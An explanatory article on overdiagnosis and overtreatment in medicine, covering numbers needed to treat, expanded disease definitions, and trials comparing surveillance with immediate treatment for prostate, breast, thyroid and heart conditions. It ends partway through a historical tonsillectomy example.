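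Comparing an NNT directly with an NNH also treats unequal outcomes as equal. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, giving 1,000 women over 50 yearly mammograms for ten years prevents one death from breast cancer and causes 50 to 200 false alarms and 2 to 10 unnecessary breast removals. The number needed to screen to prevent a death is therefore 1,000, while the NNH is 5 to 20 for a false alarm and 100 to 500 for an unnecessary breast removal. The harms are far more common than the benefit, but few people would consider a false alarm as bad as a death. Some women will accept these harms for a small chance of avoiding death from breast cancer and others won't, and the researchers don't think either choice is wrong.

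An NNT from a trial is also an average, and it may describe hardly any of the participants. Suppose half the patients in a trial of the heart drug have a baseline risk of 7% and the other half 1%. With an average risk of 4%, the trial would find an NNT of 100 and an NNH of 100, and the drug would seem to do as much harm as good. But for every 1,000 people treated, it prevents 17.5 heart attacks in the high-risk half and 2.5 in the low-risk half, while harming 10 people in each. Doctors should therefore give it only to the high-risk patients.

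Doctors sometimes misjudge which patients to test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used machine learning to estimate patients' risk of a heart attack, then compared the estimates with doctors' testing decisions and patients' later outcomes. Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who didn't benefit, and failed to test others whose risk was predictably high. Cutting all heart testing by the same proportion would reduce waste among low-risk patients but leave even more high-risk patients without a test they needed.

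## Deciding where disease begins: wider definitions and treated risk factors

Blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol and bone density vary smoothly from person to person, so expert committees have to choose the number at which disease begins. Most people just past that number feel well, and doctors treat them to prevent heart attacks, strokes or fractures.

In *Changing The Rules*, Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin explain that mildly abnormal readings are far more common than very abnormal ones, so moving a cut-off even slightly towards the average adds a great many patients. The new patients are at the lowest risk of anyone with the diagnosis, so their number needed to treat is the highest, but they can still have side effects. Welch once prescribed a blood sugar drug to a 74-year-old man with mild diabetes and no symptoms. Six months later the man's blood sugar fell so low that he blacked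 out while driving and broke his neck. He stopped the drug, and at 90 he had no complications of diabetes.

In the late 1990s, American experts lowered or proposed lowering four cut-offs. Schwartz and Woloshin estimated the effect in *Changing disease definitions* (1999), using a national health survey. Meetings & Conventions' *Health Beat* (1999) reported their figures:

| Condition | Old cut-off | New cut-off | Added patients | Increase |
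|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (fasting blood sugar, mg/dL) | 140 | 126 | 1.7 million | 14% |
| High blood pressure (mmHg) | 160/100 | 140/90 | 13.5 million | 35% |
| High cholesterol (mg/dL) | 240 | 200 | 42.6 million | 86% |
| Overweight (body mass index) | 27 | 25 | 29.5 million | 42% |

Together, the changes raised the share of adults with at least one of these conditions from 58% to 75%. The new cholesterol threshold of 200 added the most patients because it is close to the American average.

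A randomised trial did support the cholesterol change. Over five years, 5% of untreated people with near-normal cholesterol had a first major heart event, compared with 3% of those treated. Welch and colleagues extend those rates over 24 years and estimate that, of 100 people treated, 8 avoid a heart event, 14 have one anyway and 78 would never have had one even without treatment. Their calculation assumes a constant yearly risk, but heart disease becomes more common with age, so 78 is probably too high.

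### Who moves the cut-offs

*Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) examined 16 publications in which American panels had changed the definitions of 14 common conditions. Ten widened the definition, one narrowed it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. None of the 16 rigorously assessed the harm of labelling more people. Six of the 15 panels mentioned possible harms, but only briefly.

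On the 14 panels that published disclosures, an average of 75% of members had financial ties to drug or device companies. On the panel that created "pre-hypertension" in 2003, 9 of 11 members had such ties. These ties don't prove that money influenced the decisions. On the one panel that narrowed a definition, for anaemia in kidney disease, 15 of 17 members had them. Welch and colleagues also suggest a more innocent explanation, that specialists care so much about preventing a disease's worst outcomes that they play down the harm of treating people who won't benefit.

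### Blood pressure: 140 or 130?

In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* cites an analysis which found that the change raised the share of American adults with hypertension from 31.9% to 45.6%. The share advised to take drugs rose much less, from 34.3% to 36.2%, because the guideline recommended only changes in diet and habits for most of the newly labelled people. But many people already on treatment needed more of it to reach the new target.

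The change relied largely on SPRINT, a trial of 9,361 people aged 50 or over with raised cardiovascular risk but without diabetes. Half, the intensive group, aimed for a systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) below 120, and the other half, the standard group, aimed for one below 140. The trial's sponsor stopped it early, after a median follow-up of 3.26 years, because the intensive group was doing better. AJMC's *SPRINT results point to more aggressive treatment of blood pressure* reports 243 major cardiovascular events in the intensive group and 319 in the standard group, or about 16 fewer per 1,000 people. *A Randomized Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control* (SPRINT Research Group, 2015) also reports fewer deaths from any cause in the intensive group. Serious kidney injury affected 4.1% of the intensive group and 2.5% of the standard group, about 16 more per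 1,000, though most of these patients recovered.

SPRINT is good evidence for treating people like its participants more intensively. Their average age was 68, and 61% had a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 15%, according to *Lipids, blood pressure and kidney update 2015*. By contrast, *Prevalence, awareness, treatment, and control of hypertension based on ACC/AHA versus JNC7*, a study of 163,770 adults in Iran, found that those who gained a diagnosis under the 2017 definition were mainly young men with few other risk factors. SPRINT also measured blood pressure with an automated device, often with the patient alone in the room. This tends to produce lower readings than an ordinary clinic does, so a SPRINT reading of 120 may correspond to a clinic reading closer to 130.

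The HOPE-3 trial, discussed in *Status of Hypertension in Tehran*, studied people more like the newly labelled group. It gave 12,705 people at intermediate risk either two blood pressure drugs or a placebo. The drugs didn't reduce cardiovascular events overall, but they did help the third of participants with the highest starting pressures, above about 143 mm Hg.

Supporters of the 2017 guideline can point to later trials. *Systolic blood pressure targets below 120 mm Hg*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 39,433 patients, found fewer deaths with intensive treatment and small absolute increases in harm. Fainting, for example, affected 0.8% of patients treated intensively and 0.5% of the others. Researchers at Tulane University estimated that reaching the 2017 goals would prevent 156,000 more deaths a year in the United States than reaching the goals of a 2014 guideline. But most of that benefit would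 go to people over 60 who are already at high risk, and it depends on patients reaching the goals.

The 2025 American guideline kept the 130/80 threshold but recommended drugs for more people. According to TCTMD's *New ACC/AHA Hypertension Guidelines Still Urge Early Treatment but With Some Twists* (2025), it advises even lower-risk people with a systolic pressure of 130 to 139 to start medication if three to six months of lifestyle changes haven't controlled it. Lower risk means a ten-year risk below 7.5%, according to the American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025). *Advancing Risk-Based Approaches in Blood Pressure Management* objects that even the lowest-risk group in the relevant trials had a risk of about 10%, so there is no direct evidence that drugs help people below that.

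European guidelines still define hypertension as 140/90 or above, though the European Society of Cardiology (2024) added a category of "elevated" blood pressure, from 120/70 to 139/89. According to *Elevated blood pressure and hypertension* (2024), the society recommends considering drugs for people in this group only if their pressure stays at 130/80 or more after three months of lifestyle changes and their cardiovascular risk is moderate to high. A healthy 40-year-old whose pressure stays at 134/84 would therefore be diagnosed with hypertension and advised to take a drug in the United States, but not in most of Europe.

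The European advice fits the trials better. The best argument for the American advice is that ten-year risk is low in almost all young people, even if high blood pressure could do them a lot of damage over 40 years. *2017 ACC/AHA Blood Pressure Classification and Cardiovascular Disease in 15 Million Adults*, a Korean study, found more cardiovascular disease at every adult age among people in the newly added range, but only a very long trial could show how much drugs would reduce their risk.

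### Prediabetes

Prediabetes means blood sugar that is above normal but below the cut-off for diabetes. In 2003 the American Diabetes Association lowered its fasting threshold for prediabetes from 110 to 100 mg/dL. The estimated number of Americans aged 40 to 74 with prediabetes then rose from 20.1 million to 41 million, according to American Medical News' *More Americans at risk for diabetes* (2004).

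Many of these people never develop diabetes. Rooney and colleagues (2021) followed Americans with an average age of about 76 for six and a half years. Of those who started with a raised fasting blood sugar, 8% developed diabetes, 44% returned to normal and 16% died. A 2018 Cochrane review of studies in adults of various ages found that 33% to 59% returned to normal within one to five years.

The risk is much higher in some groups. The Diabetes Prevention Program, an American trial, recruited overweight people with abnormal results on two kinds of blood sugar test. About 11% of the placebo group developed diabetes each year, and a programme of diet and exercise cut that to about 5%. People with the same label can therefore have a higher risk of diabetes in one year than Rooney's participants had over six years.

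### Rose's argument for treating modest risk

In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. If 100 people have a 20% risk of a heart attack and 900 have a 5% risk, the high-risk group will have 20 heart attacks and the others 45. A drug that cuts the risk by a quarter prevents 5 heart attacks if only the high-risk group takes it, and about 16 if everybody does.

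Panels have used this argument to widen definitions. Most hip fractures occur in women whose bones are too dense to count as osteoporotic, and the National Osteoporosis Foundation cited this in 2003 when it raised the bone density below which it advised treatment. Welch and colleagues put the number of women added at 6.7 million.

Rose's arithmetic is right, but it leaves out side effects. If the drug in the example causes something as bad as a heart attack in 1% of the people who take it, treating the 900 lower-risk people prevents about 11 heart attacks and harms 9 people. Rose preferred to lower everyone's risk slightly, for instance by reducing salt in foods such as bread, which can prevent strokes without giving anybody a diagnosis. He wanted much stronger evidence before healthy people took drugs for decades.

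### A checklist for changing a definition

*Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases* (Doust, Vandvik and colleagues, 2017) lists eight questions for panels to answer before they change a definition. These questions could be applied to "clinical obesity", a diagnosis that an international commission proposed in *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* in 2025. Doctors usually diagnose obesity from a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more. The commission also asks for a waist measurement or a direct measurement of body fat in most cases. It separates clinical obesity, in which excess fat already impairs the organs or daily life, from preclinical obesity, in which it doesn't.

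Fourman and colleagues (2025) applied the new definition to about 301,000 Americans in the All of Us research programme. The table uses their figures.

| Question | Answer for clinical obesity |
|---|---|
| 1. What is different? | Diagnosis requires excess fat and impaired health, instead of a high BMI alone |
| 2. How many people does it affect? | 42.9% had obesity by BMI; 36.1% have clinical obesity, and 68.6% have either clinical or preclinical obesity |
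| 3. What prompted the change? | BMI can label muscular people obese and miss people whose fat is making them ill |
| 4. Does it predict outcomes better? | Probably, though partly because the definition already includes signs of illness |
| 5. Is it precise and repeatable? | Doubtful, since breathlessness or knee pain can have other causes |
| 6. What is the added benefit? | Unclear, because the main drug trials chose patients largely by BMI |
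| 7. What is the added harm? | More people get a label, and those with preclinical obesity could lose access to treatment |
| 8. What is the net effect? | Unknown |

Whether this change widens or narrows the definition depends on what doctors and insurers do about preclinical obesity. If they don't act on it, fewer people count as ill than before, but if they treat it like other "pre-diseases", the number of patients rises by more than half. Arya Sharma, an obesity physician, defended a similar definition in *How Will Patients Benefit From Redefining Obesity?* (2017), arguing that some people above the BMI threshold wouldn't benefit from treatment while many below it would.

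A trial can sometimes answer the questions about benefit and harm. Doust and colleagues illustrated their checklist with gestational diabetes, which is high blood sugar that begins in pregnancy. Tikkinen (2025) cites gestational diabetes as a condition where wider criteria doubled the number of cases without improving outcomes. In New Zealand, Crowther and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 4,061 pregnant women to a lower or higher diagnostic cut-off. In the lower cut-off group, 15.3% of women were diagnosed, compared with 6.1% in the higher cut-off group, but the share of unusually large babies, the main outcome, hardly differed (8.8% and 8.9%).

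The trial doesn't quite settle the question. Among women whose blood sugar fell between the two cut-offs, about 6% of those treated had a large baby, compared with 18% of those untreated. These women made up only about a tenth of each group, so even a benefit that large would have changed the overall rate by only about one percentage point, too little for the trial to detect reliably.

### Taking the word "cancer" away

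Experts can also narrow a disease by renaming its mildest form. In 2016 an international group led by the pathologist Yuri Nikiforov did this for a thyroid tumour that stays inside its capsule. The group reviewed 109 patients with such tumours, and after 10 to 26 years all were alive with no sign of the disease. Among 101 patients with similar tumours that had grown into or through the capsule, 12 had a recurrence, spread or other bad outcome. The group replaced "carcinoma" in the name of the contained tumour with "neoplasm", a word for any abnormal growth. They estimated that the new name would affect more than 45,000 patients a year worldwide.

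Patients still need an operation, because a pathologist has to examine the whole capsule to make the diagnosis. The new name can spare them radioactive iodine treatment, life as a cancer patient, and a second operation to remove the rest of the thyroid. It would not have prevented most of South Korea's overdiagnosis, which involved other kinds of small papillary tumour.

Low-grade prostate cancer is harder to rename, but Eggener and colleagues argued for doing so in *Low-Grade Prostate Cancer: Time to Stop Calling It Cancer* (2022), because these tumours almost never spread and the word "cancer" frightens men into treatment they don't need. Names affect choices, at least hypothetical ones. When Omer and colleagues (2013) asked 394 women to imagine they had a very early breast abnormality, 47% chose surgery when it was called "noninvasive cancer" and 34% when it was called a "breast lesion".

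Opponents reply that low-grade prostate tumours invade the surrounding tissue, as cancers do, and that a biopsy samples only part of the gland. Some men whose biopsy shows only low-grade disease also have a more dangerous tumour that the needle missed. A pathologist can examine the whole thyroid tumour before naming it, but has only the biopsy samples when diagnosing the prostate. If a man with low-grade disease is told he doesn't have cancer, he may skip the follow-up tests that would find the dangerous tumour.

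## Choosing to wait, and waiting safely: trials of surveillance against treatment

A man with a low-grade prostate tumour can have treatment now or wait. To find out how much harm waiting does, researchers randomly assign patients to immediate treatment or to a plan for waiting, and compare their outcomes. These plans include active surveillance, in which doctors still aim for a cure, and watchful waiting, in which they usually do not, so a trial of one is weak evidence about the other.

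### How trials of waiting can mislead

Most trials try to show that one option is better than another. If such a trial finds no significant difference, the two options may be equally good, or the trial may have had too few deaths to tell them apart. A non-inferiority trial asks a different question: is waiting worse by more than an amount that the researchers fixed beforehand? That amount is the margin, and waiting passes if:

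upper confidence limit of (risk with waiting − risk with treatment) < margin

If the non-inferiority margin is 5 percentage points and waiting is 1 point worse, a confidence interval from −2 to 4 shows that waiting is non-inferior, but one from −4 to 6 does not, because it extends past the margin. The margin is a judgement about what patients would accept. A 5-point margin allows up to 50 extra bad outcomes per 1,000 people, which may be reasonable for a treatable complication but hardly for death.

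Patients also change their minds. If surgery cuts the risk of death from 10% to 5%, but 40% of each group switches to the other group's option, the risk becomes 8% in the waiting group and 7% in the surgery group. A true difference of 5 percentage points shrinks to 1. In an ordinary trial, this can hide a real benefit of surgery. In a non-inferiority trial, it can make waiting seem acceptable when it isn't. Some crossover is planned, however, because patients under surveillance are meant to be treated if they get worse. These trials therefore compare starting with surveillance to starting with treatment, and can't show what would happen to people who were never treated.

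Short follow-up favours waiting when a disease progresses slowly. The Scandinavian trial SPCG-4 compared prostate surgery with watchful waiting. Its first results, published in 2002 after about six years of follow-up, showed no significant difference in total deaths. After 15 years, surgery had lowered the risk of dying of prostate cancer by about 6 percentage points. *Active surveillance should not be routinely considered in ISUP grade group 2* gives a reduction of 12 points after 23 years, and Uppsala University's *Early prostate cancer surgery extended life* (2024) reports 17 points after 30 years.

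### ProtecT: 15 years of monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy

ProtecT is the largest trial of the choice that men face after a PSA test. Between 1999 and 2009, 82,429 British men aged 50 to 69 had the test, and 2,664 turned out to have cancer confined to the prostate. Of these, 1,643 agreed to let chance decide their treatment. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) report what had happened after a median of 15 years:

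| Outcome | Active monitoring (545 men) | Surgery (553) | Radiotherapy (545) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Died of any cause | 124 (22.8%) | 117 (21.2%) | 115 (21.1%) |
| Developed metastases | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Started long-term hormone treatment | 69 (12.7%) | 40 (7.2%) | 42 (7.7%) |
| Had surgery or radiotherapy at some point | 333 (61.1%) | 500 (90.4%) | 504 (92.5%) |

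The differences in deaths could easily be due to chance. But immediate treatment halved the number of men whose cancer spread, and spread matters to patients even if they die of something else.

Treatment also caused lasting side effects, which Donovan and colleagues (2023) tracked for 12 years in a companion paper. At six months, 46% of the surgery group wore pads for leaking urine, against 4% of the monitoring group. By year 12 the figures were 24% and 11%. At seven years, 18% of the surgery group had erections firm enough for intercourse, compared with 30% on monitoring and 27% after radiotherapy. Radiotherapy caused more bowel trouble, and 12% of that group reported faecal leakage at year 12, twice the share in the other groups.

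If 1,000 such men had surgery instead of monitoring, about 47 fewer would develop metastases within 15 years, and about 130 more would be wearing pads at year 12. Surgery might also prevent a few deaths from prostate cancer, but the trial can't establish that.

About 30% of the monitored men had surgery or radiotherapy within three years, often without any evidence that the cancer had progressed. By year 15, only 24.4% were alive and had never had any treatment. ProtecT therefore provides much stronger evidence for delaying treatment than for refusing it permanently.

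Fifteen years of follow-up may also be too short to show a difference in deaths. Hamdy and colleagues had expected the extra metastases at year 10 to lead to extra deaths by year 15, but they didn't. Of 22 monitored men who had metastases by year 10, only three had died of prostate cancer five years later, probably in part because drugs for advanced disease have improved. But the median age at diagnosis was 62, so many of the men have decades of risk ahead of them.

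### Why surgery saved lives in Scandinavia

SPCG-4 recruited 695 men between 1989 and 1999. HealthDay (2018) reports that by the end of 2017, 261 of the 347 men assigned to surgery had died, 71 of them from prostate cancer. In the watchful-waiting group, 292 of 348 had died, 110 from prostate cancer. Over 30 years, the surgery group lived 2.2 years longer on average.

The American trial PIVOT, which began in 1994, had a less definite result. It was meant to enrol 2,000 men but enrolled only 731. *Future Prospects in the Diagnosis and Management of Localized Prostate Cancer* reports that after a median of ten years, 47.0% of the surgery group and 49.9% of the observation group had died. With follow-up of up to 22 years, the figures were 68% and 73%, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from about 1 percentage point in favour of observation to 12 in favour of surgery.

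| | SPCG-4 | PIVOT | ProtecT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors found the cancers | Mostly symptoms or a lump they could feel | Half too small to feel | PSA test |
| What the waiting group got | Watchful waiting | Observation | Monitoring, with curative treatment available |
| Prostate cancer deaths, waiting | 31.6% | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| Prostate cancer deaths, surgery | 20.5% | 5.8% | 2.2% |
| Follow-up | Up to 29 years | Median 10 years | Median 15 years |

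Length of follow-up explains only part of the contrast. At 15 years, about 21% of the watchful-waiting group in SPCG-4 had died of prostate cancer, roughly seven times the share in ProtecT's monitoring group. The main reason is how doctors found the tumours. *Time without PSA recurrence after radical prostatectomy as a predictor* reports that around 75% of the SPCG-4 men had a cancer that a doctor could feel. Such cancers are more advanced than most of those found by PSA testing. *Prostate-specific antigen-based screening* reports that only 12% of the SPCG-4 tumours were too small to feel, compared with 50% in PIVOT.

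Surgery may reduce the risk of death from prostate cancer by a similar proportion in both kinds of patient. In SPCG-4 the reduction was 45%. In ProtecT it was an estimated 34%, with a confidence interval from a 69% reduction to a 39% increase. If surgery cuts the risk by 45% in everyone, it lowers a 21% risk by 9.5 percentage points and a 3.1% risk by 1.4. So the two trials don't contradict each other. Surgery prevents fewer deaths among men whose cancer was found through a PSA test because far fewer of them would die of it without surgery.

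The two trials also treated their waiting groups differently. Doctors in SPCG-4 offered mainly hormone treatment once symptoms appeared, while ProtecT's monitored men could still have curative treatment, and most did. That should have narrowed the difference in outcomes between ProtecT's groups.

Critics of PIVOT think people have read too much into it. *Pragmatic clinical trials for localized prostate cancer* objects that 42% of the men were low-risk and only 21% high-risk, so the trial mostly tested surgery on men who didn't need it, which made surgery look less effective. That is a fair objection to citing PIVOT to show that surgery doesn't work, but not to citing it as evidence that low-risk men have little to gain from surgery.

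In Uppsala University's *Surgery unnecessary for many prostate cancer patients* (2018), the SPCG-4 researchers say that because PSA tests now find so many harmless tumours, more men should be monitored and treated only if there are signs of advanced cancer.

### Early breast lesions and small thyroid cancers

In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells line a milk duct but haven't invaded the surrounding breast. Some cases become invasive cancer and many never do, but doctors nearly always operate. The American trial COMET compared surgery with monitoring in women over 40 with low-risk DCIS. Women in the monitoring group were to have a mammogram every six months, and surgery only if invasive cancer appeared. Women in either group could take hormone-blocking drugs.

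Hwang and colleagues (2024) reported the two-year results in JAMA. Invasive cancer had appeared in the affected breast in 4.2% of the 484 women assigned to monitoring and 5.9% of the 473 assigned to standard care. The difference was 1.7 percentage points in favor of monitoring. The upper confidence limit for the difference was 0.95 points in favor of standard care, well within the noninferiority margin of 5 points.

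The result is less reassuring than it looks. Only 264 women in the standard-care group (56%) had surgery, as did 82 in the monitoring group (17%), which makes the groups more alike. The outcome also favours monitoring in the short run. When a surgeon removes the lesion, a pathologist examines all of it and sometimes finds an invasive cancer that the biopsy missed. The same hidden cancer in a monitored woman doesn't count until a mammogram shows it. Median follow-up was only about three years, and DCIS can take a decade or more to become dangerous. COMET shows that monitoring is safe enough to keep studying, and the researchers plan to follow the women for ten years. A companion study of the same women found similar anxiety and quality of life in both groups over two years.

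Doctors in Japan have watched small thyroid cancers for much longer. Kuma Hospital in Kobe began offering surveillance in 1993 to adults with papillary tumours of up to 10 mm, as long as the tumour hadn't reached the lymph nodes and didn't lie against the windpipe or the nerve to the vocal cords. Ito and colleagues (2014) followed 1,235 of these patients. Within ten years about 8% of tumours had grown by 3 mm or more, and 3.8% of patients had developed cancer in the lymph nodes. Nobody had distant spread or died of thyroid cancer. Tumours grew most often in patients under 40.

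These patients and their doctors chose surveillance rather than having it assigned at random, and the hospital excluded tumours that looked riskier, so comparing them with surgical patients is a poor way to measure what surgery adds. But nobody in the surveillance group died, so surgery could hardly have improved survival. Complications were more common with surgery. Oda and colleagues (2016) found permanent damage to the parathyroid glands in 1.6% of patients who had immediate surgery at Kuma and in 0.08% of those who started with surveillance. These results are good evidence for watching such tumours once doctors have found them. Not detecting them in the first place, which was the aim of South Korea's later guidelines, would spare patients the surveillance as well.

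### Stable heart disease and painless hernias

In ISCHEMIA, Maron and colleagues (2020) studied 5,179 people with narrowed coronary arteries and clear signs of poor blood supply to the heart. Everyone got drugs and advice on diet and exercise. Half also had a catheter examination straight away, followed by a stent or bypass surgery where possible. The others had these procedures only if drugs failed.

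After six months, 5.3% of the early-procedure group had died or had a heart attack or other major heart event, against 3.4% of the other group, because the procedures themselves caused some heart attacks. By five years, the early-procedure group had the slightly lower rate (16.4% against 18.2%). A shorter trial would therefore have made early procedures look harmful, and a longer one might have made them look better. The number of deaths was almost identical, at 145 and 144. After seven years, 12.7% of the early-procedure group and 13.4% of the other group had died. Fewer people in the early-procedure group had died of heart disease, but more had died of other causes, and nobody has explained why.

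The procedures did relieve chest pain, especially in people who had it often. Pain relief is a reason to have one, but it probably won't prolong the patient's life. ISCHEMIA excluded people with a recent heart attack, a very weak heart or a narrowed left main artery, so its results don't apply to them.

Surgeons used to repair almost every inguinal hernia, a bulge of tissue through the wall of the groin, because they feared the bowel would get trapped and lose its blood supply. Fitzgibbons and colleagues (2006) assigned 720 men with few or no symptoms to either repair or watchful waiting. After two years, pain limited the activities of 5.1% of the waiting group and 2.2% of the repair group, a difference that could be due to chance. Trapped tissue needed emergency treatment about 1.8 times per 1,000 patient-years.

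By then 23% of the waiting group had had the operation, mostly because of pain. When the researchers later followed up men from this group, they estimated that 68% had the operation within ten years, as did 79% of those over 65. Even so, waiting had let about a third of the men avoid surgery for ten years, and the rest had lost little by postponing it. A man who would be a poor candidate for surgery in ten years might still prefer to have it now.

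### When early treatment won

For years doctors held back HIV drugs until a patient's CD4 count, a measure of the immune cells that the virus destroys, had fallen. The drugs had unpleasant side effects, and patients with high counts felt well. The START trial (2015) enrolled 4,685 people with counts above 500. Half began treatment at once, and half waited until the count fell to 350 or they developed AIDS. After an average of three years, 42 people in the early group and 96 in the waiting group had died or developed a serious illness, a reduction of 57%. An independent monitoring board advised the researchers to offer everyone treatment.

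Most of the serious illnesses happened while patients' CD4 counts were still above 500, too high to trigger treatment, so monitoring the count more carefully would not have prevented them. Treatment also makes people with HIV much less likely to infect others, a benefit that the trial's main outcome didn't include.

Severe aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, and doctors usually replace the valve once symptoms begin. In the EARLY TAVR trial, Généreux and colleagues (2024) assigned 901 people with the condition but no symptoms either to have a new valve fitted through a catheter or to have regular check-ups. After a median of 3.8 years, 26.8% of the early-treatment group and 45.3% of the check-up group had died, had a stroke or been admitted to hospital unexpectedly with a heart problem.

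Nearly all of that difference came from hospital admissions (20.9% against 41.7%). Deaths hardly differed, at 8.4% and 9.2%. Patients and doctors knew who was waiting for a valve, which may have made admission more likely for those patients. The valve's manufacturer paid for the trial. EVOLVED, a smaller British trial in patients with scarred heart muscle, found no clear reduction in deaths and admissions. The stronger argument for early replacement is that 87% of the check-up group had a new valve by the end of the study anyway. For most of them, waiting meant having the same procedure about a year later, sometimes after a frightening deterioration.

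Crossover was also high in the hernia trial, but a hernia rarely does irreversible damage while the patient waits. The safety of waiting depends less on how many patients eventually need treatment than on whether doctors get a warning before delay makes treatment less effective.

### A prostate surveillance programme, step by step

The table shows what a surveillance programme involves, based on the 2026 guidelines of the European Association of Urology (EAU) and *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). Grade group is a pathologist's rating, from 1 to 5, of how aggressive the cells look.

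| Decision | EAU advice |
|---|---|
| Who can join | Grade group 1, PSA below 10 ng/mL, no sign on examination that the tumour has left the prostate, life expectancy above ten years |
| Who can't | Men whose biopsy shows cribriform or intraductal cancer, two dangerous growth patterns |
| PSA test | At least every six months |
| Rectal examination | Usually once a year |
| Repeat biopsy | Every two to three years |
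| Extra MRI and biopsy | PSA doubling in less than three years |
| Change to treatment | After a biopsy confirms progression |
| When to stop | Life expectancy falls below ten years; change to watchful waiting |

The EAU also allows surveillance for a few men in grade group 2 with very little of the more aggressive pattern, provided they accept a higher risk of spread.

Getting the first diagnosis right matters most. In the ASIST trial, men with a new grade group 1 diagnosis had a second biopsy, which showed a higher grade in 78 of 259 (30%). The first biopsy had probably missed the highest-grade part of these tumours, which had not changed since. ProtecT had the same problem. By current standards, about a third of its men had intermediate or high-risk disease, and half of those who developed metastases had started in grade group 1. If a man had no MRI before his first biopsy, the EAU advises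 an MRI and a confirmatory biopsy before he commits to surveillance.

Triggers work in two stages, so that an alarming test leads to a better test before it leads to an operation. Suppose a man's PSA rises from 5 to 7.5 in 18 months. Its doubling time is:

1.5 × ln 2 / ln(7.5 / 5) ≈ 2.6 years

This is under three years, so he has an MRI and a biopsy. If the biopsy still shows only grade group 1, he carries on as before. If it shows grade group 3, his doctor discusses surgery or radiotherapy. Many earlier programmes treated men on the basis of a fast PSA rise alone, though *Active Surveillance for Prostate Cancer* describes the evidence for doing so as limited. Since PSA also rises for reasons other than cancer, some men must have had unnecessary surgery under the older rule.

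MRI can't replace the repeat biopsies. Rodríguez-Parras and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which MRI detected 59% of progressions and correctly cleared 75% of men whose cancer hadn't progressed. If the cancer has progressed in 20 of 100 men, MRI will flag about 12 of them, miss 8, and wrongly flag another 20 men. The EAU lets selected men skip a biopsy if their scans are stable and their PSA is low for the size of their prostate, but it calls this a weak recommendation.

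In Canary PASS, an American surveillance programme with 2,155 men, an estimated 49% had treatment within ten years, 1.4% developed metastases and 0.1% died of prostate cancer. Results were worse in ordinary care in Ontario. Among 21,282 men there with low-grade prostate cancer, 98.1% of those on surveillance had not died of the disease after ten years, about one percentage point fewer than among those who had immediate treatment. The groups may have differed in other ways, but surveillance could plausibly work less well where nobody enforces the schedule.

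### Living with an untreated cancer

The evidence is mixed on whether, as doctors often assume, a man who knows he has cancer will be too anxious to leave it untreated. *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring* reports no difference in anxiety or depression between the ProtecT groups, and a review of 34 studies found no consistent psychological harm from monitoring, though few of the studies were good. Averages can hide a minority who suffer badly. Hamdy and colleagues think anxiety, in patients or their doctors, probably explains many of the early switches to treatment in ProtecT.

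ProtecT's rules made such switches easy. A 50% rise in PSA within a year triggered a review, as did any concern from the patient or doctor, and the review could lead to surgery. *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety* reports that nurses ran the monitoring with support from urologists, and that staff told men at the outset that the cancer might progress unnoticed and become incurable. This warning is honest but frightening, so it probably helps to tell a man at the same time how often this happens, which results will lead to which tests, and that he can choose treatment later without having failed. If he wants to stop monitoring because he can't sleep, his doctor should treat that as a valid reason and not record it as progression.

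### Signs that a programme is failing

Too little testing is the most dangerous failure, because surveillance then becomes watchful waiting without anyone deciding on it. Insurance claims showed that only 39% of older American men who didn't have immediate treatment began a recognisable monitoring schedule within a year. Some of the rest may have chosen watchful waiting, but claims data don't distinguish them from men whom the clinic had lost track of. A clinic can distinguish them if it records each man's aim and calls those who miss a test.

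Surveillance can also fail by leading to too much treatment. A pooled analysis of 26 groups of men on surveillance found that 8.8% a year switched to treatment. At a constant rate, that comes to 1 − 0.912¹⁰, or 60%, after ten years, close to the 55% in ProtecT. A clinic where far more men switch should check how many had a biopsy that confirmed progression, because if most didn't, the clinic is only postponing overtreatment.

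A low death rate doesn't prove that a surveillance programme is safe until patients have been followed for many years. An early report from PRIAS, an international surveillance study, reported 100% prostate cancer survival, but the median follow-up was 1.6 years, and almost nobody dies of low-risk prostate cancer that soon. Metastases appear earlier than deaths, and clinics should investigate each one to see whether the man missed his tests, the first biopsy missed the tumour, or the trigger for treatment came too late.

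## Recognising a bias toward action in clinicians and patients

In ProtecT, the British prostate cancer trial, many of the monitored men soon had surgery or radiotherapy without any sign that the cancer had progressed. A preference for acting could explain some of those treatments, but so could sensible caution. Researchers can't tell which from one patient's notes, so they have to compare many decisions, preferably about patients with little need of treatment.

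### Tonsils in New York

In 1934 the American Child Health Association published a study of 1,000 eleven-year-olds in New York City, 611 of whom had already had their tonsils out. Doctors examined the other 389 and recommended surgery for nearly half. A second group of doctors then examined the children who had passed, and a third group examined those who passed again. The paediatrician Harry Bakwin retold the study in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1945, with these numbers:

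| Examination | Children examined | Recommended for surgery | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 389 | 174 | 45% |
| Second | 215 | 99 | 46% |
| Third | 116 | 51 | 44% |

Only 65 children were left. (*Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence* wrongly describes them as the only ones who hadn't had the operation. The doctors in the study only recommended surgery.)

If the first doctors had picked out the children with diseased tonsils, the second group should have found very few. Suppose instead that the doctors had ignored the tonsils and drawn lots, choosing 45% of the children each time. After three rounds, the number left would be:

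389 × 0.55³ ≈ 65

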